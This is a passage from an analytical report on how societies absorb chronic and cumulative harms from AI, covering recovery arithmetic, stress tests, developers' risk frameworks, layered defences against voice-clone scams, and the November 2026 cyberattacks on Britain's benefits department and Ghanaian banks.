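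If the second attack instead comes after four weeks, when service has recovered to 80%, it removes another 40 points. Service drops to 40% and takes 12 weeks to recover. The average shortfall in the first four weeks is 30 points, so the loss over that period is 120. The loss after the second attack is ½ × 60 × 12 = 360. The total is 480, which is 50% more than for the same two attacks a year apart.

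How far service falls can matter more than the total loss. If urgent patients start missing treatment when service drops below 50%, a single attack never pushes service that low, but the overlapping attacks keep it there for two weeks. If exhausted staff restore only 2.5 points a week after the second attack, recovery takes 24 weeks and the total loss rises to 840.

The extra loss in this example depends on the assumption that a fixed number of technicians restore a fixed amount each week, so repairs from the second attack have to wait until those from the first are finished. If the city could instead close a fifth of the remaining gap each week, by bringing in more help when damage was worse, the total loss would equal the sum of the losses each attack would cause alone, whatever the time between them. An assessor should therefore check whether repair sped up in past recoveries when there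 was more damage.

Two weeks at half service also give the same area as one week with no service. Treating them as equal may be fair for library loans, but it is wrong for dialysis, where patients can survive a reduced schedule for a while but not a complete stop.

### Indicators, stress tests and exercises

A resilience curve needs a specified shock, which a stress test provides and indicators don't. Bank regulators, for example, specify a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital at the end of it. A stress test also has a pass mark, so it can be used to answer the question that the Australian trial had to leave open.

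The same approach works for the benefits appeals line, which has staff for 4,000 calls a week and normally gets 3,000. Suppose the line passes if nobody waits more than two weeks. If one wave of errors brings 5,000 extra calls, 4,000 callers are left over and the last of them waits a week, so the line passes. If a wave comes every three weeks, the line can't clear the backlog between waves. The backlog reaches 10,000 at the fourth wave, which makes the wait two and a half weeks, so the line fails.

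An exercise tests people by having officials respond to an invented emergency, around a table or on a simulated network. They may discover, for example, that the hospital's emergency number belongs to someone who has retired.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Which resources exist, and where they are missing | Whether anyone can use them in time, and how much is enough |
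| Stress test | Whether a service stays above a chosen minimum in a specified shock | Shocks nobody specified, and behaviour the model leaves out |
| Exercise | Whether people know their roles and can reach each other | How often such an event will happen, and how they would cope in its third month |

Exercises are usually short, which makes them poor tests of chronic harm, because staff who manage well for two days may not manage for a year. An organiser can partly correct for this by starting the exercise with half the staff absent and an old backlog of work.

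Governments have begun to include AI in this work. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The playbook covers who should tell whom, but not how many incidents the country could handle at once. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI-driven shocks to financial markets. To be useful for assessing cumulative harm, these tests would have to simulate many firms' AI systems failing together, since each bank might survive if only its own system failed.

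### When every release looks small

Knowing how much a country can absorb helps only if somebody compares it with the total. Decisions about AI models mostly concern one release at a time, which can hide a large total, as in the earlier example where each release raised fraud by 3%. Suppose each release instead adds 5% to the risk left by the ones before it. After 20 of them, the risk is

1.05²⁰ = 2.65

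times what it was at the start. Most of that rise would happen even without compounding, because 20 additions of 5% of the original risk would double it.

If the country could bear one and a half times the original risk, the ninth release would cross the limit. An assessor who compared the total with the original level would then see a rise of 55%. Assigning blame would be harder, because the ninth developer added no more than the eighth.

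The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring any added risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues in particular against comparing an open-weight model with the previous open-weight model.

Risks don't always add up like this. If 20 models can all write the same fraudulent email, a criminal needs only one of them, and the others add almost no risk. This is the best argument for looking at marginal risk, because blocking a release that adds no risk would deprive its users of some benefit and protect nobody. The 5% assumption suits releases that each bring a new ability, a lower price or a new group of users. An assessor has to find out which kind of release is involved before multiplying.

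*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal from November, would match precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models. Open-weight models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, and those well below would get lighter checks. This saves effort, but the standard rises as closed models improve. A model that needed the strictest checks this year could qualify for light ones next year, even though it could do the same harm. The proposal acknowledges that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could cause later, since users can retrain it.

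### How developers treat rivals' releases

Some developers use fixed baselines to decide when a model is dangerous. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk depends on whether a model helps people meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for one of its thresholds. With a fixed baseline, a model doesn't fall below the threshold just because a rival has already released an equally capable one.

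Rivals matter more when developers decide on safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model at the High threshold until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has really changed, and to announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

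The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may relax. Like any marginal test, the check on overall risk could miss several adjustments that are each too small to count as meaningful but together add up to a meaningful increase. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so an assessor should check whether these clauses are still in it.

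Anthropic used to promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable in absolute terms, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Its policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

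That version offers some protection against risk that rises too gradually to be noticed. Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains for each threat, even when its own contribution is small. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how it warned the public. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning visible, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic would have to stop.

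GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February rewrite, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Silent Revision* (2026), which looks for undisclosed changes in such frameworks, gives some reason to watch for this. It found a passage that had changed from not releasing a high-risk model to deploying it with mitigations.

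Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in late November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause limits what Anthropic adds, but other developers can still release models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for companies and governments to pace the most advanced AI together and promises concrete proposals. Neither company has said how much a society can bear in total or how developers would divide that amount.

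### How the United States shares out water pollution

Regulators have had to divide a total before. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, American states list the rivers and lakes that are still too polluted. For each pollutant they then calculate a "total maximum daily load", the most that the water can receive and still meet its quality standard. They divide it up like this:

total load = shares for permitted sources + shares for diffuse sources and nature + margin of safety

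Permitted sources are mostly pipes, such as a sewage works' outlet. Diffuse sources include fertiliser that rain washes off fields. The margin of safety allows for errors in the calculation.

Suppose a lake can absorb 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year (the figures are invented). Nature supplies 200 and the regulator holds back 100, which leaves 700 for a sewage works and the surrounding farms. If they already use all of it, a new factory can't add even 30 kilograms, however small that seems, until someone else gives up the same amount.

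The largest such plan covers Chesapeake Bay. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency limited the nitrogen entering the bay to 185.9 million pounds a year and divided that limit among six states and Washington, D.C. They missed their 2025 deadline for putting all the necessary measures in place. Much of the shortfall was in reducing farm runoff, which does not flow from a pipe that a regulator can inspect.

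Another dispute was over whether pollution limits had to be daily. The agency had approved yearly and seasonal limits for Washington's Anacostia River. A river can lose most of its fish after one bad storm even if pollution stays within the yearly limit. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the requirement for "daily" limits had to be taken literally.

For the appeals line, the same calculation starts from its spare capacity of 1,000 calls a week. Holding back 200 as a margin of safety leaves 800. A quarter of the people who receive a wrong letter ring the line, so it can handle 3,200 wrong letters a week. The offices send 200,000 letters a week, so at most 1.6% can be wrong. A ministry can divide that allowance among its departments and test each chatbot against it.

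The limit has to apply to each week, for the same reason as in the Anacostia case. A chatbot that makes no errors for five weeks and gets 10% of its letters wrong in the sixth has an average error rate close to 1.6%, but it leaves 4,000 callers waiting.

### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

AI harms have no common unit, unlike phosphorus pollution, where a kilogram has much the same effect whoever released it. Nobody can say how many fake court citations equal one stolen identity. It is more practical to set a separate limit for each institution, in the unit it already uses, such as calls, claims or hours of staff time. Harms that take up the same staff's time then share a limit, even if they have nothing else in common. These limits would not count a loss of trust or privacy that is never reported to an institution.

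The sources are also harder to trace. A company that provides a chatbot can measure its error rate, much as a sewage works can measure what leaves its pipe. Open-weight models are more like farm runoff, because the developer can't see who is using them or for what. A regulator could use complaints and surveys to estimate these models' combined share of the harm, then subtract it from the total allowed before dividing the rest. But the developers it can reach would then have to cut back to make up for those it can't, and they would have good reason to object. Criminals will also switch to whichever model has the loosest controls, a problem that water regulators face less.

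For most AI harms, nobody knows the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second update that November, lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk levels as a limitation of developers' safety frameworks. Frameworks sometimes refer to limits without giving numbers. *Silent Revision* records that xAI once accepted a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A later version of xAI's framework refers instead to acceptance criteria with "a margin of security", which means little unless the threshold is also stated.

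The appeals line has a known threshold because somebody counts its staff and calls. Hospitals, courts and fraud teams could calculate their thresholds the same way, starting with a cautious figure and revising it after each stress test. Even one engineered pandemic is unacceptable, so a limit would have to apply to its probability, which is much harder to estimate. Shared limits are therefore most promising for frequent harms that people can recover from.

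A country can also raise the limit by hiring staff or improving its defences. The 2025 safety report says greater resilience could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Funding for resilience has been small compared with spending on AI itself. Bengio and colleagues mention up to £4 million in British government grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. They think people tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are spread widely. For instance, a bank that pays for better fraud detection also protects customers of banks that paid nothing.

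## Building layers of defence and testing them together

Several layers of defence can protect a person's savings from a scammer who uses a cloned voice. The company that makes the voice-cloning software can refuse the request, the victim can hang up, the bank's fraud checks can block the payment, and the police may still be able to freeze the money afterwards. A power station's operator designs its layers of defence in depth and can inspect all of them, but society's layers belong to companies, families and public bodies, most of which never talk to each other. An assessor therefore first has to work out what the layers are.

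### Where a defence can act

Bernardi and colleagues sort measures against AI harm by where they interrupt the chain from a capability to its final impact. Some act on the capability itself, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it to a small group first. Others, which they call adaptation, reduce the harm a given capability causes. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage after that.

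Suppose a criminal sends tailored phishing emails to staff at an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. One possible remedy is to keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't be sure which stolen plans are real.

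Prison sentences count as avoidance, although they come after the crime, because the threat of prison deters people. For election interference, the most drastic remedy is to hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

### A cloned voice, from the developer to the helpline

In an invented example, a woman gets a call in her grandson's voice. The caller says he has crashed a car and needs $9,000 for bail within the hour.

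The developer of the voice software has the first chance to stop this, by asking for proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning. That doesn't help if the caller runs an open-weight voice model on his own computer. The phone company might block the call because the number is fake. If the call gets through, the grandmother can hang up and ring her grandson on his usual number. SecurityBrief Australia reports similar advice to call back directly or look up the official number independently, and to contact the bank immediately after sharing any financial details. The bank can hold a large first payment to an unfamiliar account.

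If she pays and then realises her mistake, her bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money. The FBI helps with such recalls through its Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The FBI's *IC3 FFKC Domestic* lists 3,574 cases within the United States in 2025, with losses of $833 million, of which $507 million (61%) was frozen. But the average loss was about $233,000, and the victims in these cases presumably reported the fraud fairly quickly. Someone who loses $9,000 and notices a week later is probably less likely to have the money frozen. Some frozen money may also not get back to its owner.

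The FBI also warns people who don't yet know they are victims. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom hadn't realised they were being defrauded, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The warnings saved an estimated total of over $225 million. The FBI referred 38 of the victims to a specialist for suicide intervention, so this layer protects more than money. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million in AI-related scam losses that the FBI recorded. AARP, an American organisation for older people, runs a free fraud helpline and online group sessions for victims.

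Criminals have started to exploit this last layer too. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports over 10,500 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams, in which fraudsters pose as lawyers or officials who can get a victim's money back. Estimated losses from these scams were $1.4 billion, more than the total for all complaints that mentioned AI. In one scheme, fraudsters impersonated staff of the FBI's complaint centre.

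Losses from AI voice scams were only about $5 million in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026), though that is probably an undercount. In 2024, a single video scam cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6 million. A finance employee made 15 transfers after joining a video call on which his chief financial officer and several colleagues were all fakes. Each familiar face must have seemed like a separate confirmation, but the same criminals had produced them all, so seeing several colleagues was no better a check than seeing one.

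### What four layers are worth

In the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The simplest way to find out is to multiply the miss rates. Suppose the software developer, the phone company, the household and the bank each miss 10% of scam attempts, and their misses are independent. Then the share that gets past all four is

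0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Out of a million attempts, 100 succeed.

Now suppose 5% of each layer's misses have one shared cause, such as a kind of fake that none of the four can recognise. Since 5% of 10% is 0.5%, the shared cause defeats all four layers in 5,000 of every million attempts. Coincidental misses by all four add about 80. Roughly fifty times as many scams succeed as before, yet each layer still misses exactly 10% when tested alone.

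| Number of layers | Successes per million, independent misses | Successes per million, 5% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | about 14,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 5,900 |
| 4 | 100 | about 5,080 |
| 5 | 10 | about 5,010 |

With the shared cause present, a fifth layer would stop only about 75 more attempts in a million, whereas halving the shared cause would stop about 2,500 more.

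Dependence can also be more gradual. A fake that is good enough to fool the phone company's filter is more likely to fool the grandmother as well, without being certain to. *Defense in Depth* (2019) represents this with a dependence factor f, which multiplies the result once for every layer after the first:

chance of getting through = pⁿ × fⁿ⁻¹

Here p is each layer's miss rate and n is the number of layers. If f is 2, four layers let through 0.0001 × 8 = 0.0008 of attempts, or 800 in a million, and a fifth layer would still stop four out of five of those. So we need to know how the layers are correlated, not just that they are, to tell whether another layer is well worth adding or almost useless.

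In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make the same calculation for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they always coincide. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a less reliable safeguard that fails in different situations from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same situations.

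Suppose a bank's filter misses 100,000 of a million scams (these figures are also invented), and the bank can add one of two products. The first misses only 5% of all scams, but 40,000 of its 50,000 misses are scams that the filter also misses. The second misses 20%, independently of the filter. Adding the first would let 40,000 scams through and adding the second only 20,000, even though the second misses four times as many scams when tested alone.

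Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely with seven ways such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share ways of failing. One is that a company may be unwilling to use a safety technique if it makes a product less useful. Testing the software would not reveal this shared cause, which could affect banks and phone companies just as easily.

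### Finding what the layers have in common

The 5% in the scam calculation is what nuclear engineers call a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate it with an eight-item checklist in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*. An analyst grades, for example, how different the components are, how well they are separated, how well people understand them and how thoroughly they are tested. A weighted formula then converts the grades into a beta factor.

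For eight identical processors in a reactor's shutdown system, the method gave a beta of 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. The software figure was higher mainly because all eight ran the same program. With 42.9% in place of 5%, about 43,000 of the million scams would succeed. This is a rough guide at best, since the grades depend on judgement and Bao and colleagues had to adapt a checklist meant for hardware. But it suggests that 5% is optimistic for several copies of the same AI model.

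An assessor can start with four likely shared causes.

| Shared cause | How it could affect the voice scam | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The phone company's filter and the bank's fraud detector run on the same AI model | Ask for the model's name and version, then run the same fakes through both |
| One supplier | Both banks rent their fraud checks from one firm, which has an outage | Compare contracts, including the suppliers' own suppliers |
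| One data source | Every detector learns from the same database of reported scams | Try a kind of scam that isn't in the database |
| One overworked team | The staff who review held payments also handle recall requests | Add up both workloads for a bad week |

Using one model for several jobs is especially tempting because it is cheap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that if the same model writes a program, defends it and tests it, a flaw the model can't detect can get through all three stages. Using a different model as a judge may help less than expected, because models used as judges favour models that resemble them. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 50 contributing sources of risk from 86 papers, including causes that aren't in the table.

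A team can also measure the overlap directly by running the same test attempts through every layer, including attempts that an earlier layer would normally have stopped. Suppose the team makes 2,000 fake scam calls and each of the four layers misses 200. If the misses were independent, probably none of the calls would get past all four layers. If ten do, that is 1 in 200, and the team can look at what those ten have in common. The test has to be fairly large, because at that rate a test of only 100 calls would have about a 61% chance of finding no such call.

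### Testing the whole chain

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, has many separate systems to protect people and equipment. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, warns that a successful test of one part of such a system doesn't show that the whole system will work. A test may exercise a sensor but not the equipment that must act on its signal. Several monitors may also rely on the same equipment to remove the beam.

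The whole response also has to finish before the damage becomes irreversible. In the voice scam, suppose the criminals empty the receiving account after six hours. The grandmother realises her mistake after two hours and spends another hour on hold. Her bank takes two hours to send the recall request, and the receiving bank takes two more to act on it. By then seven hours have passed and the money has gone, even though each bank may have met its own target.

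Some accelerator faults develop too quickly for any active response, so engineers install permanent absorbers in the beam's path. The nearest equivalent at a bank is a fixed delay on large first payments, which works even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

A joint exercise can reveal problems like these if it includes the people who run every layer. The organiser might simulate a wave of scams at two banks on a Friday evening, with their shared supplier out of action, and see whether the banks, the police and the helpline can reach each other. The first layer may stop everything and leave the others untested, so the exercise is worth repeating with that layer switched off. In GridEx, which the North American power industry runs every two years, utilities and governments respond together to simulated attacks on the grid.

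Organisers of these tests should include at least one event that seems too large to be credible. When an electrical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, much more helium escaped into the tunnel than in the worst case an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Organisers should also count false alarms. Sakharov notes that frequent unnecessary shutdowns can hide genuine faults. Similarly, if a bank holds thousands of legitimate payments, its staff may learn to release held payments without checking them.

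### Evidence on particular measures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. It describes some measures as fairly mature, including plans for responding to cyberattacks, and others as at an early stage, such as software that detects AI-generated content. It also lists screening orders for synthetic DNA, media literacy and human review of AI decisions.

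DNA screening has the advantage of acting at a physical bottleneck, since someone with a dangerous genetic sequence still needs a way to make the DNA. But researchers reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned toxin genes could get past some screening software. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues still find gaps in putting incident response plans into practice.

The same document is fairly positive about watermarks, hidden marks that identify content as AI-generated, although people can remove them. It compares them to fingerprints, which are useful to the police even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them. It concludes that the biggest obstacle to their use is getting companies to adopt common standards.

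A few recent trials have measured how much training and human judgement help, and the results aren't encouraging. In one, published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Staff who received training after falling for an email had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained staff. The trial used ordinary phishing emails, so training against voice scams might do better or worse.

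Listening carefully is also a weak defence. In experiments that Sarah Barrington and colleagues published in 2025, people recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time and mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. A household that relies on listening therefore misses far more than the 10% assumed above, and voice software has improved since. Ringing back on a known number doesn't depend on hearing a difference.

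Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested human review by giving 44 doctors in Pakistan medical cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored an average of 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received advice without errors. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. The trial was small, but it shows that trained experts can let an AI's mistakes through when their job is to make the final decision.

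Each of these studies tested one layer. None measured how often the same attack would fool the software, the person and the institution behind them, and the calculation for several layers requires that figure.

### Objections to adding layers

Multiplying miss rates assumes that every attempt must get past every layer, but attackers look for ways around them. A gang that clones voices with an open-weight model and sends a courier to collect cash avoids both the software developer and the bank. Even if the two remaining layers fail independently, 1 attempt in 100 succeeds instead of 1 in 10,000. AI also makes repeated attempts cheap. At 1 success in 10,000, a gang that places 10,000 automated calls has a 63% chance of at least one success.

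Still, getting around a layer usually makes an attack riskier or harder to scale. A courier has to go to the victim's house, where the police can arrest him, and he can't visit a thousand houses in an afternoon. It also makes sense to put the most effort into steps that the different routes share. Whether the money leaves by bank transfer or in an envelope, the grandmother has to believe the story first.

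The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a different problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which is that safety devices can cause accidents by complicating a system whose parts affect each other quickly. In 1966, a piece of metal added for safety came loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that hiring more guards for nuclear sites could make theft easier, because any new guard might help the thieves. Recovery scams pose a similar problem, because each official body that offers to help victims is another that a fraudster can impersonate.

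Bao and colleagues' results suggest that redundancy can still be worth its complexity. In their model, replacing older safety controls with a highly redundant digital design roughly halved the rate of core damage after an ordinary plant disturbance. But a model includes only the failures its designers thought of, which is what worried Perrow. And over 95% of the new shutdown system's remaining chance of failure came from a single common cause that more processors wouldn't prevent, a mechanical fault that stops the control rods from dropping.

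Some layers also add more complexity than others. A one-day hold on large payments to new accounts has few ways to go wrong, whereas another AI detector adds a supplier, more software updates and another system with access to customers' data.

Sagan also warned that people may take less care when they know others are on guard. Suppose this raises the miss rate of each of the four layers in the scam example from 10% to 20%. Then 1,600 attempts in a million succeed instead of 100, which is a serious loss, but a single layer that misses 10% would let through 100,000. If their misses are independent, four layers would do worse than that single layer only if each missed more than about 56%.

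Layers that relax their checks may not stay independent. If the bank's staff assume the phone company has already filtered out the fakes, they will be least suspicious of the calls it missed. One way to discourage this is to send planted scams to each layer separately and publish how many it misses. Making each company pay for losses it should have prevented would give it another reason to stay alert.

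### Restricting AI or strengthening society

Governments with limited money and attention must divide them between restricting AI capabilities and helping society handle them. Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions will get harder to maintain because training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had together trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to more and more small firms, and perhaps eventually to individuals.

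Restrictions also block useful work. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and vaccine researchers. On this view, people who focus on restricting AI neglect both the benefits they give up and what happens once someone gets round the restriction.

The case for restriction is that society may not adapt in time. Bernardi and colleagues themselves note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but some harms, such as deaths from an engineered pandemic, are irreversible. Dung and Mai add that if the available safety techniques tend to fail together, companies should develop and deploy potentially catastrophic systems more cautiously. On this view, people who rely on resilience neglect speed and irreversible harm. They may also leave the public to bear losses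 from risks that developers created, since, as the 2026 safety report points out, developers would bear only part of those losses.

Bernardi and colleagues want society both to restrict AI capabilities and to adapt to them. They compare this to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. About 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, according to an OECD estimate they cite. Restricting a capability can also give society more time to adapt (a longer "adaptation buffer"), but the extra time helps little unless people use it to build defences.

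The right balance depends on the threat. Anyone can already download voice-cloning software, so further restrictions on it would probably achieve less than payment delays and the habit of ringing back. The case for restricting help with making a pandemic virus is much stronger, because stockpiles and hospitals can only limit the deaths after an outbreak has begun.

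## Keeping services running when damage continues

After a flood, a council can pay its crews overtime, spend its emergency fund and borrow pumps from the next county, and ministers promise money. These measures work because the flood ends, which gives the crews time to rest and the council time to refill the fund and review what went wrong. When harm is chronic, the next event comes before the council has recovered. The crews are still tired, the fund is half empty, the neighbouring counties have the same trouble and ministers have moved on to other matters.

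### Repair against inflow

Whether a service can keep going depends on a simple balance:

unrepaired damage next month = unrepaired damage now + new damage − repairs

Suppose a bank gets 500 new cases of identity theft a month, and its staff can resolve 450 (the figures here are invented). The backlog grows by 50 a month. After a year it reaches 600, and a new victim waits about 40 days for help. Hiring enough staff to resolve 500 cases a month stops the growth but leaves the backlog at 600. To clear it within another year, the bank needs enough staff to resolve 550 a month.

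Unrepaired damage can also cause new damage, since a thief who still has somebody's details can use them again. Say the staff now handle 520 cases a month and 500 new ones arrive, but every 100 open cases lead to five more thefts a month. With 300 open cases there are 15 extra thefts, and the backlog still shrinks by five a month. Above 400 open cases the backlog grows, so one bad week that pushes it from 300 to 500 would turn a slow recovery into a slow decline, with 25 extra thefts and five more open cases a month. An assessor who compared only the 520 repairs with the 500 new cases would still expect the backlog to shrink.

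Real figures for both incoming problems and resolved ones are rare, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, publishes them for complaints. Its *DWP Complaints Statistics to December 2025* (2026) shows that it received 7,730 complaints in the last quarter of 2025 and closed 6,560. Complaints had risen by 19% in a year and closures by 9%. A single quarter doesn't prove much, because a complaint that arrives just before Christmas will normally close in January. Still, the department doesn't seem to have had much spare capacity when a cyberattack hit it eleven months later.

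### Britain: payments without the website

The Department for Work and Pensions detected the attack late on Thursday 26 November 2026. Most of the disruption came from the department taking online services down as a precaution, according to its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026). The 8.4 million people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could not reach the online journals where they report changes, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). Online services for pensions and disability benefits also went down, as did the one families use to report a death.

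Regular payments, about 2.5 million a day, continued. At first this was partly because the department had sent Friday's payments earlier in the week, according to a Guardian report cited in Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a digest of press coverage. The following week's payments are therefore a better test of whether the department could keep paying people. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge, told parliament that any missed payments were unrelated to the attack. When an MP asked how many payments people had missed each day, the government did not give a number in its reply (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

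The department put 600 extra staff on its phone lines from Monday 30 November. Universal Credit came back online on 2 December after six days offline, but pensions and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, stayed offline. *Universal Credit Website Back Online* (Carter, 2026) reports that staff still had to check new claimants' identity documents by phone or at a jobcentre, and that the department gave no date for full service. A day later, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) warned claimants that access might still be intermittent.

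The department promised not to penalise anyone who missed an appointment or couldn't report a change because of the attack. People who couldn't make a new claim can usually ask for it to start from the day they first tried. But Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists three disability benefits that can't be backdated: Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance. People could still claim these by phone if they got through. If a benefit paid £100 a week (an invented figure), someone who took six days to get through would lose about £86 for good.

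I grade the attackers' use of AI as "probable" rather than confirmed. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, first said the attack's speed and nature indicated AI tools, then said within minutes that the government was "confirming" it. His office used only the weaker wording. The government has not described the method, named a suspect or said which agency made the assessment. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Burnham also told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That makes AI more likely here, but hackers had fast automated tools long before they had AI agents.

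### Ghana: lower limits on payments

On Friday 27 November, customers of Access Bank, GCB Bank, First Atlantic Bank and Fidelity Bank had trouble using banking apps and USSD, the dial-in menus that work on even the cheapest phones. The trouble lasted several days, according to *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. *Bank of Ghana imposes transaction limits after cyber attacks* (2026), in the same newspaper, reported that many people couldn't access their money.

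Two days later the central bank lowered the daily limits on bank accounts and mobile-money wallets and set daily and monthly limits for mobile-money agents, the shopkeepers who exchange cash for phone credit. EconoTimes' *Bank of Ghana Tightens Digital-Payment Limits Amid Cyberattack Reports* (2026) notes that the bank's announcement gave no amounts. Customers who needed to move more had to visit a branch and prove who they were, and banks had to stay open longer to serve them. The governor, Johnson Asiama, had warned at a bankers' dinner the night before that money can pass from a payment firm to a bank account or wallet and then into cryptocurrency over a weekend. Lower limits reduce how much money leaves before somebody notices a theft, though they don't stop the theft itself.

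The central bank found no evidence that the attackers had compromised deposits, and smaller payments could continue wherever the systems worked. The bank suggested cash machines, branches, agents and USSD as alternatives to the apps, although USSD had also failed at several banks. An assessor should check whether any fallback could fail from the same cause as the service it replaces.

The limits protected depositors but delayed people who had to make large payments. Mobile money carried more than 4 trillion cedis in 2025, or about 11 billion a day. If the limits held up 1% of that (a guess, since the amounts are secret), they delayed 110 million cedis a day. A trader who pays suppliers by phone would lose a morning queuing at a branch, and one in a village without a branch would lose more time. One opposition MP said businesses had halted and individuals had reported losses. The central bank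 promised to reassess the limits as conditions changed, and Business Day Ghana's *CYBER ATTACKS* (2026) was still reporting them on 3 December.

The evidence that AI was used is weaker than in Britain. Asiama spoke of "agent swarm cyber-attacks", and GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) explains that in such attacks many AI agents share information and use valid passwords to blend in. But that isn't evidence that anyone used this method in Accra. The New Statesman finds the link plausible because several services failed within 48 hours, though a fault at a shared supplier could do the same. The magazine also notes that the central bank did not confirm that AI was used. A minister told parliament on 1 December that the government knew who was responsible and how they had done it, but until the government publishes its findings, an assessor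 can only describe the use of AI as alleged.

The two countries protected different things partly because their services work differently. A pension arrives on schedule without the pensioner doing anything, so Britain could close the website and keep paying. A mobile-money payment happens only when a customer makes it, so closing the system would have stopped the payments too. It is worth checking before an attack whether each essential service would still work if the public couldn't log in.

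### What it costs to absorb damage

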